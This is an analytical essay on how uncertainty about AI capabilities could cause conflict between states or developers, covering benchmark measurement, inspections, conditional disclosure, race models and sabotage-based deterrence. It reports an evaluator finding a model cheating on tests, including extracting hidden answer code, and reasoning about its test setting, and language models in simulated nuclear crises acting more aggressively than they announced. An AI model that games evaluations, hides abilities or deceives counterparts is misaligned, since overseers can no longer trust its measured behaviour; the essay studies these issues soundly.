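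The length of the war suggests that misjudgement about who would win was not its only cause. Russia's failure at Kyiv corrected that estimate within weeks, but Re: Russia cites military analysts who found that Russia's political aims in 2024 and 2025 were almost the same as at the start. Those aims can explain why the war continued, but they explain less well why Russia invaded when it did and with such a small force. Those choices make most sense if Russia's leaders expected little resistance and a weak Western response.

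## How well holders of advanced AI could judge one another's strength

Before Russia invaded Ukraine, analysts could count its tanks and soldiers, but they still misjudged what its army could do. Governments or companies with advanced AI would have much of their strength in software, which is harder to count, so they might misjudge each other even more than states do now. But AI could also improve intelligence and inspections, and AI systems might one day prove facts about themselves that a government can't prove about its army.

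### What a rival can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Satellite images show its buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and analysts can use these to estimate how much computing it can do. The images don't show which AI model is running inside, how efficient its algorithms are, or whether the developer has a better, unreleased model.

Suppose that A and B have identical data centres, each providing 10 units of strength, and that a side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. B's algorithms are ordinary, but A's could make its computers anywhere from one to four times as useful as B's. A's strength is then between 10 and 40 units, and its chance of winning is between 50% and 80%. B could measure A's data centre perfectly and still not know where in that range A is.

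Developers may exaggerate their strength to attract customers and investors or to deter rivals, or hide it so that nobody copies their methods or prepares against them. A rival could learn much more from a spy inside the leading project than from satellite images. But secret intelligence can cause wars, as in the earlier example where B demanded too much because it didn't know that A's spies had succeeded.

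### Measuring a model from close up

Even a tester with the developer's cooperation can struggle to measure how capable a model is. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR use the finished model and read the model's unedited reasoning, which is far more access than a foreign government could expect.

METR's main measure of a model is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended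 on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Which figure is used also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer notes that the lowest puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest is more than ten times as long.

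METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for judging whether a model can do honest work. A rival government might reasonably disagree, because a model that can find and exploit a flaw in a test may also be good at finding flaws in an opponent's computer systems. That skill could matter more in a conflict than finishing the task as instructed.

METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A rival government would probably not receive those scores, and would have reason to doubt them if it did. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

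A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and worries that later models could learn to hide bad behaviour from their developers. If models could hide abilities too, developers might misjudge their own strength, as Russian leaders misjudged their army's strength.

### Two scores for one model

The second example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model needs a harness to take the test, which is software that connects it to the games and controls what it can remember between moves. In September 2026 the test's creator reported results for OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses.

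According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The 99.9% result cost less. With its reasoning setting turned off, the model still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness.

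According to ARC Prize, the two scores measure different things. The Standard harness score compares models under the same conditions, and the other score shows what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. A rival trying to judge the threat would probably care more about the second score, but it might not know what tools the developer had.

The higher score was also better publicity. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. News reports then exaggerated the improvement by comparing this figure with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored on the Standard harness. TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had done the same.

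OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the official setup understated GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the two settings put the model ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The argument has some merit, because people use models together with software. But if each developer chooses its own test conditions, outsiders can't easily tell who is ahead.

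On the Standard harness, the score still rises from 7.8% for the older OpenAI model to 62.7% for the newer one. METR tested the older model in June, and ARC Prize reported on the newer one in September. Japan's military reforms before 1904 took about a decade, yet Russia underestimated them. An accurate estimate of a rival's AI could be badly out of date after one summer.

A developer that publishes test scores may also have kept other results to itself. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and reveal only some of the results. This sender can't persuade as well as one who could commit to hiding nothing, provided that the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra experiments the sender can run and that the sender would gain from picking among the results.

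Suppose a weak model has a 10% chance of scoring above 90% on some test. A developer that ran the test ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one such score to publish. A rival that didn't know the number of runs would discount the score, so it would also give too little credit to a developer whose strong model scored that high in a single run.

### From a test score to a chance of winning

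Even a perfect test score would not measure a side's chance of winning a conflict. ARC-AGI-3 uses games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. METR's measure covers software tasks. The result of a conflict would also depend on how many copies of a model each side could run, how well it had connected them to its weapons and factories, and how well the other side could defend itself.

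The standard measure of military power predicts the outcomes of disputes between states poorly, even though there is a long record of such disputes to learn from. No comparable record exists for holders of advanced AI, so two rivals could agree on every test score and still disagree about what the scores implied for their relative strength.

Suppose that A's model has a time horizon of 64 hours and B's has a time horizon of 16. A's analysts assume that strength is proportional to the number of hours, so they put A's chance of winning at 64/80, or 80%. B's analysts assume that each doubling of the time horizon adds the same amount of strength. Counting from one minute, A's model has doubled about 11.9 times and B's about 9.9 times, so they put A's chance at 55% and B's at 45%. The two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 125%, so if their combined losses from war would be worth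 less than a quarter of the prize, no settlement would look better than war to both.

Neither side in this example is hiding anything about its model, so this is the kind of disagreement that Smith and Stam described. Better measurement would not resolve it, though experience might. Smaller clashes between AI systems, for example in computer networks, could show which rule was closer to the truth before the two sides risked war.

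### Inspections that reveal too much

Governments could reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from secrecy. AI could help intelligence agencies search more images and documents, and an agreement could let inspectors examine data centres, computing records and models. A government that feared a surprise would then have less reason to assume the worst.

A side that allows inspection has to trust that its rival won't misuse what it learns. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes this as a commitment problem that worsens when AI systems can process and exploit information on a large scale. Unlike a tank, a model is a set of files, so an inspector with full access might be able to steal it.

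*Conditional Recall* also considers inspectors who can be made to forget. An AI inspector could in principle examine a model inside a sealed computer, report only whether the model exceeded an agreed limit, and then lose its memory of everything else. Both sides would have to trust the computer and the inspector's code, and a government would refuse if it thought its rival had hidden a way to smuggle information out. Checking the computer and code may still be easier than the original verification problem.

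### Disclosure on conditions

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show why the right to inspect might not prevent a war and how a more sophisticated agreement could. They add inspectors to Slantchev and Tarar's two-type model. B can prove its strength by letting the inspectors in, but they would also discover which of two equally likely places contains a weak point in its defences. A would attack the weak point if it knew the location, but would lose too much from a wrong guess to attack without knowing.

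Economists have often found that people who can prove good news will do so. If the strongest types disclose their strength, others will infer that anyone silent is weaker, so the next strongest disclose too, and so on until almost every type's strength is known. Here the process doesn't start, because inspections that prove the strongest type's strength also reveal a weak point. In the earlier two-type example, strong B has a war value of 0.6. If it lets inspectors in, A will offer exactly 0.6 and then attack the weak point. If the attack reduces B's payoff by 0.1, B ends up with 0.5, which is less than its war value, so it prefers to keep its secret and fight.

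DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side make its disclosure depend on what the other side has committed to do. They build on program equilibrium, in which each player sends a computer program to act on its behalf and each program can read the other's code. In a simple version, a program cooperates if the other program is identical and refuses otherwise. Neither player can then gain by sending a program that cheats, because the other program would detect the difference and refuse to cooperate.

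For a dispute like the one between A and B, the agreement could work as follows:

1. A's program commits to giving B 0.62 if it is strong and 0.32 if it is weak, and to leaving the weak point alone.
2. B's program checks this commitment. If it is there, B's program reveals B's true strength and accepts the agreed share.
3. If either program finds that the other is different, it withholds its information and follows a plan to punish the other side.

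Under conditional disclosure, both types of B get 0.02 more than their war value. If A thinks B has a 0.5 probability of being strong, A expects 0.53, compared with 0.45 from its best single offer without disclosure. Even at a probability of 0.2, A expects 0.62 instead of 0.60. By Fey and Ramsay's test, no ordinary bargaining procedure could guarantee peace in that second case, but conditional disclosure can because B's claim comes with proof.

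The general result is a "folk theorem", which in game theory describes every outcome that some equilibrium can produce. In these games, the two sides can reach any feasible outcome that gives each type of player at least what it could expect while the other side punished it. That includes every such outcome that avoids wasteful war.

The theorem is less helpful on how the two sides would choose among these outcomes. A's program might be written to give strong B 0.62, and B's to give it 0.75. Either agreement would avoid war, but the programs would not match, so each would begin its punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton address part of the matching problem with programs that don't have to be identical, but the two sides would still have to bargain over the terms.

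The paper also describes the required transparency and commitment as "inaccessible to current systems" and presents the model as an upper limit on what advanced agents could achieve. A government would need to give its program real control over its offers and its forces, since otherwise its leaders could take the information and attack anyway. The program could also reveal only what its owner knew. If METR and OpenAI can't tell whether a model's time horizon is 11 hours or 270, a rival can't find out by reading the program's code.

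### When disclosure backfires

The ability to prove facts can also hurt the side that has it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) includes an example in which an AI system can reveal to a possible attacker whether a defender is strong. If the defender is strong, the system will want to reveal this to deter the attacker, so the attacker can treat silence as proof that the defender is weak.

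Suppose the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it makes a minor attack and the defender loses 1. If the attacker knows, it doesn't attack a strong defender but makes a major attack on a weak one, which loses 5. The defender therefore loses an average of 2.5 with the AI system and 1 without it. The defender would do better if the system could commit in advance to disclosing nothing, but without such a commitment a promise of silence isn't believable.

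Transparency between AI agents carries a related risk. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises research in which agents can simulate each other before acting. Simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave the agents worse off by making new threats possible. For example, an agent that could show a rival its code could prove that it would carry out a threat, however much it would harm itself by doing so.

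*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists information asymmetries as one of seven risk factors in systems with many AI agents, because private information can lead to failed coordination, deception and conflict. Bargaining and deception are two of its main examples. Possible remedies include methods for revealing private information and work on making AI systems truthful.

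Hammond and colleagues note that such factors are not unique to AI, but that AI agents may create different versions of them and allow different solutions. They add that making each agent loyal to its owner would not prevent conflict between owners with opposing interests. Likewise, a system that always told its own government the truth might still bluff a foreign one if its government wanted it to.

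### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

AI systems might also advise leaders on what a rival would do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models would behave as leaders themselves. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

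In each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. At nuclear levels, there was a 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make an action more extreme than the one the model chose, and only that model was told about the accident.

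Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if it was within 50 points on a scale running from −95 to 1,000.

| Model | Matched its announcement | Went further | Did less | Games in which it reached the level of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 79% |

Averages obscure some of the deception because it varied with the level of escalation. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels, but 60% to 70% of its actions at higher levels went further than it had announced. Its rivals could see this pattern in the record of past turns but didn't adapt to it.

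By Payne's count, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This figure may be somewhat too high, because his scale ranks threats against cities above limited nuclear strikes, so a model that only made a threat could be counted as having used the weapons. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the accident rule escalated. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the rival de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

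The models also misjudged each other. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against another model. It won 75% of games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. In one of these games, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear warnings as a bluff, and GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. Gemini had relied on GPT-5.2's earlier restraint, which no longer predicted its behavior as the deadline approached.

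This was a mistake about resolve, since the simulation gave each model an assessment of both sides' forces every turn, including its own side's share of their total conventional and nuclear power. The experiment therefore shows that language models can misread a rival's intentions, but it doesn't test whether they would misjudge hidden strength.

It also shows little about whether they would reach a settlement, because the models could not propose a division of the territory that would take effect if both accepted it. Since the rules rewarded whichever side escalated more, refusing to make concessions may have been sensible. Some instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, both leaders were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant total annihilation.

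Real governments have cabinets, generals and allies who can object, and their leaders know that people will die. Payne adds that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions and that newer models may behave differently. The games had no human players for comparison, though he cites a 2024 study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The results are weak evidence about how often states with advanced AI would go to war, but they are a good reason to test AI advisers carefully before a crisis.

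### Whether knowing more makes a race safer

If inspections did give rivals accurate estimates of each other's strength, they would remove one cause of war but could strengthen another, the incentive to attack before losing an advantage. In Powell's two-year example, A attacks because it knows that it will soon lose its advantage. If A had wrongly expected the odds to stay the same, the two sides could have settled. News that a rival was close to a breakthrough in AI could likewise prompt an attack, particularly if the breakthrough might give the rival a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else.

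In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that knowing more about capabilities can lead developers to take greater risks with safety. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. If the winner avoids disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is how much they mind losing.

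The model covers three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. With two teams, its equations give the following chances of disaster.

| Maximum capability | How much teams mind losing (e) | Know neither capability | Know only their own | Know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
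| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row shows the effect that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned about. When both capabilities are public, the size of the leader's lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If it chose a safety level above 0.2, the other team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to overtake it. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that don't know the race is this close have less reason to cut safety so far.

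Information doesn't always increase the danger, however. In the third row, two teams that know only their own capabilities run a greater risk than two teams that know both. Here a team needs a lead of only 0.5 to be completely safe, because its rival minds losing less and is less willing to risk a disaster to avoid it. A leader that knows it is this far ahead can be fully cautious, while one that knows only its own capability has to worry that the race is close. Even in this simple model, then, information can raise or lower the risk. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager returned to the relationship between the two in later work.

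The model is about accidents caused by haste, and its teams can't attack each other or agree to slow down. If a verified safety agreement were possible, learning that the race was close might give them a reason to sign it. Without one, publishing capabilities would help most when it showed the leader that its lead was secure, and could do the most harm when it showed that the race was close.

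## Leaving a party out of a settlement when its strength is uncertain

A side that believes its lead is secure may see no reason to give a weaker party a share of what it wins or a say in the outcome. It can settle with others instead, or with nobody. In the bargaining model, excluding the weaker party is the same as offering it nothing. This avoids war only if that party would rather accept nothing than fight, which depends on how strong it is. With advanced AI, the weaker party's strength would be hard to measure.

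### An offer of nothing

In this hypothetical example, A is the stronger side and B is the party it may leave out of the settlement. B would win a war with probability 0.05 if it is weak and 0.30 if it is strong, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. War is therefore worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to a weak B and 0.30 − 0.1 = 0.20 to a strong B, so a weak B would accept a settlement that gives it nothing. As in the earlier two-type model, A knows only the probability q that B is strong.

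| A's choice | Result if B is weak | Result if B is strong | What A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give B 0.20 | A keeps 0.80 | A keeps 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Exclude B | A keeps 1 | War, worth 0.70 − 0.1 = 0.60 to A | 1 − 0.4q |

Exclusion pays A whenever q is below 0.5. If war would cost A 0.5 instead of 0.1, a war with strong B would be worth only 0.20 to A, and the limit would fall to 0.25. In general, if strong B's chance of winning is pS, exclusion pays when

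q < (pS − cB) / (pS + cA).

Now suppose that A's leaders put q at 0.1. Their intelligence agencies, AI developers and allies each have part of the evidence, and anyone who pooled it all would put q at 0.6.

| | War costs A 0.1 | War costs A 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| What A thinks exclusion is worth | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| What exclusion is worth on the pooled evidence | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| What A would keep by giving B 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

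A excludes B in both cases, believing that the risk of war is 10% when it is 60%. A loses 0.04 on average from this mistake in the first case and 0.28 in the second. The greater losses from war in the second case should make A more careful, but A's estimate of the risk is so low that it excludes B anyway. B loses 0.08 on average in either case. This loss falls entirely on weak B, because strong B gets 0.20 whether it fights or settles.

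Some mistaken estimates would not change A's best choice. If the pooled evidence put q at 0.4 and war cost A 0.1, A would still do best to exclude B, with a 40% risk of war. War after an exclusion therefore doesn't prove that the stronger side misjudged anything, since it may have knowingly accepted the risk.

### Whether a decisive advantage makes mistakes irrelevant

Mistakes about relative strength might stop mattering if the leader got far enough ahead. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other respects, big enough to let its holder take over the world completely. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires that the holder be able to keep this position indefinitely.

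In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how AI might produce such a lead. If only one state had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work), it could keep inventing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, so its advantage would not depend on any single weapon. Critics point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a few months could be enough if AI systems took over AI research and each generation designed the next.

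The bargaining model supports part of this argument. If even strong B had only a 2% chance of winning, war would be worth 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08 to it, and both types would accept a settlement that gave them nothing. A could then be completely wrong about B's type without causing a war. The same is true whenever the strongest type's chance of winning is below its cost of fighting.

But A still has to know that its lead is decisive, which is a judgement of relative strength. The exclusion example covers this case if "strong B" means that A's lead is not decisive. A side that is 90% sure its lead is decisive puts q at 0.1, as A's leaders did above when the evidence pointed to 0.6.

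B's losses from fighting, as a share of what is at stake, also depend on what exclusion would take from it. If exclusion would end B's existence as an independent state, B may value the outcome so highly that its losses from fighting equal only 0.01 of that value. It would then fight even with a 2% chance of winning. A party will therefore accept worse odds in a war the more completely a settlement excludes it.

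Nuclear weapons add a difficulty, because a state that can't win may still be able to do terrible damage. Patell and Guest note that to have a decisive advantage, a state must reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would take several demanding technical achievements at once. According to the editors' summary in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AI as capable as people across most tasks would not make this possible against a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker could not rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its systems from outside networks.

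If war would do A damage worth five times the prize, the formula above implies that excluding B would benefit A only if A was at least about 96% sure that B was weak. Hendrycks and Khoja think that superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence. Even if that is technically possible, Fearon's point about testing would still apply, because a leader couldn't easily confirm beforehand that a disarming strike would work. The case for ignoring mistakes therefore seems sound only if the leader knows that it has a decisive advantage, rather than merely believing it does.

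### Attacking before the lead is secure

A party that expects to lose everything later has a reason to fight now. Suppose that strong B's chance of winning is 0.30 today but will fall to almost nothing once A completes its AI project. If B expects exclusion, it can fight now for an expected payoff of 0.20 or wait and get nothing, so it fights. This is Powell's commitment problem, and it makes the danger of war greatest before A's advantage is secure.

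*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that states will sabotage any rival's AI project that threatens to give that rival sole dominance. It proposes turning this expectation into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Responses could escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and then wider hostilities. One proposed red line is fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems at once.

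Much of the criticism concerns what rivals would know about each other's AI programs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, describes two possible errors. The United States might attack China over a stockpile of advanced chips that was only meant for a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a better model design and fail to act in time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors.

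According to the commentary, each side might attack because it expects the other to, and a country close to success would have a reason to understate its progress to avoid provoking sabotage. But a state that hides its strength makes its rivals more likely to exclude it from a settlement, and makes them distrust any rival that seems to be behind.

*Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay that presents its author's own views, argues that the plan is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but the threat works only if they can already see when a rival crosses the red line. The essay also argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games on superintelligence that the essay's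 author had seen, sabotage slowed AI development but never stopped it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it. Suppose success is worth 1, and sabotage works 80% of the time and leaves the developer no worse off than if it had stopped. Carrying on is then worth 0.2 on average and stopping is worth 0, so the developer has reason to continue. To deter it, successful sabotage would have to impose a further loss of more than 0.25. That would mean attacking things other than the AI project, which carries the greatest risk of uncontrolled escalation according to MIRI's essay.

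Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics are mostly describing dangers of the race itself, which would exist without MAIM. They accept that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. But they expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that red lines don't need to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid.

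The reply is right that rivals would fear each other with or without a doctrine. It does less to solve misjudged strength, because a developer that underestimates its rivals' ability to sabotage it will ignore their threats. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, the first attacks will show the developer that it has crossed a line. In that case the two sides would learn about each other by fighting, which deterrence is supposed to make unnecessary.

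Another approach is to make AI projects harder to disrupt, so that nobody gains much by attacking them. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the systems that support American AI more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. Resilience may therefore deter small attacks but make large ones more likely. That makes the restraint in Mazarr's proposal important, because a rival that doesn't expect to be excluded has less need to attack at all.

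Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the danger during this period also depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Even if AI could never make a disarming first strike possible, a government that thought its rival was about to gain that ability might attack to stop it.

### When the leader's intentions are the secret

A could try to prevent an attack by promising B a share, but B must believe that A will keep the promise once A is dominant. Suppose strong B thinks there is an even chance that A will take the share back. A promise of 0.20 is then worth only 0.10 to B, so A would have to promise 0.40 to make its promise worth 0.20. If A kept its word, it would be left with 0.60, the same as it would get from a war with strong B. B's distrust can therefore mean that A does at least as well by excluding B, even when A intends to keep its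 promise and is certain that B is strong.

Patell and Guest consider how the United States could reduce this distrust. By restraint they mean a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy. In their main model, both sides know that the leader will gain a decisive advantage if nobody stops it, so its future strength is no secret. Only the leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive. The game has three steps:

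1. The leader sends a signal of restraint, which may cost it something.
2. The rival sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would hurt both sides.
3. If there is no war, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival.

Suppose each side would lose 10 in a war, and the rival would lose 100 if dominated. An aggressive leader would gain 100 from dominating the rival, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. The rival attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 10%, because it then expects to lose more than 10 by waiting.

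In this game, a leader can't prove good intentions by burning resources, because an aggressive leader gains more from being believed than a restrained one does. A restrained leader would burn up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would burn up to 110, because it would avoid the war and also gain 100 afterwards. The aggressive leader would therefore match any amount the restrained leader was willing to burn, so the rival learns nothing from seeing it burned.

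A penalty for breaking the promise can make it believable. If the leader would lose at least 100 by dominating the rival, even an aggressive leader prefers to keep its word. Both types of leader can then make the same promise, and the rival can trust it even though it still can't tell which type it faces.

It is hard to find a large enough penalty. Breaking a public promise damages a government's reputation, but American voters might not punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if they thought their country had gained. Other countries might be unable to punish a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest therefore also discuss escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leading state forfeits if it breaks its promise. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could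 seize or destroy them if the United States attacked.

Escrow has problems too. A sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. If the leader got its property back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack the next day, although the delay might give its rivals time to catch up. An aggressive leader might also take the property back by force, so the host would have to destroy it quickly.

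A leader could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to confirm that these limits worked and that the leader had no secret systems without them. They would also have to worry that an AI system that refused to attack might still help build one that would not refuse. Patell and Guest regard these ideas as speculative and say that reliable refusal is an unsolved technical problem.

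They add that a restrained leader may become aggressive as domination comes within reach, or may lose office to someone aggressive. In their example, the rival would attack if it put the chance of such a change above 10%. This is a good objection to relying on a leader's character, but it doesn't fit their own model, in which a large enough penalty would also restrain an aggressive leader. A change of leader would undo that arrangement only if the new leader valued domination more than avoiding the penalty.

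Reassuring the rival is easier if it is unsure that domination is possible at all. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that AI could produce a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then dominate others. Multiplying these gives a 12.5% chance of domination, which is high enough that the rival attacks. If signs of restraint lowered only the last figure, to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 7.5% and the rival would wait. Weak measures such as regular diplomacy or stronger congressional control over the use of force might then be enough.

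Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately. Both claims can hold, because ordinary assurances fail in the first example, where the advantage is certain, while a modest amount of trust could prevent the war in the second, where it is doubtful. That doubt protects the leader from attack, but it may disappear just as the leader's project nears success.

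### Where the comparison with war between states weakens

The bargaining model has two sides, but a leader in AI might exclude many parties from a settlement at once. Suppose that a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength of those fighting, and that A has a strength of 57 and each of three excluded parties has 3. Alone, each party has a 3/60, or 5%, chance of winning, so it would accept getting nothing if war cost it 10% of the value of what is in dispute. Together they have a 9/66, or about 14%, chance, which isn't enough if war still costs each of them 10%, or 30% in total. They would fight if cooperating reduced their total cost to 10%. A could therefore judge each party's strength correctly and still face a war because it misjudged whether they would cooperate.

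Coalitions also have weaknesses. The members have to agree on how to divide what they win, each would rather let the others fight, and A can offer one of them a share to leave. But under MAIM the excluded parties would not need to act together, since Hendrycks and colleagues expect any rival that can sabotage a project to do so. If each of five rivals independently had a 10% chance of crippling the project, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one would succeed.

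A weak party can also turn to sabotage instead of fighting or giving in. In the exclusion example, weak B accepts getting nothing because it would expect to lose more from war than it gained. Suppose it can attempt sabotage, which reduces its payoff by 0.01 but has a 10% chance of forcing A to grant it a share of 0.20. The attempt has an expected value of 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.01, so weak B makes it. An exclusion that would be safe in a model with only war and peace can therefore still lead to conflict.

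Small attacks could in principle help two sides correct their estimates without the losses of a war, but A learns little about B's strength from an attack it can't trace to B. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever the saboteur is. That may be true of deterrence, but it doesn't help leaders decide which rivals they can safely leave out of a settlement.

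The comparison with war between states is weakest if the outcome is permanent. States that misjudge each other can usually learn from the first battles and change their terms, and a defeated state may recover and bargain again. A decisive strategic advantage would leave no later chance to correct an unfair settlement or punish a broken promise. A leader would also have no earlier cases from which to learn how often such judgements are wrong.

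Patell and Guest note, however, that rivals might expect the advantage to be temporary. The rivals would then need assurance only until they caught up, and the leader would have to consider how an excluded party might treat it afterwards.
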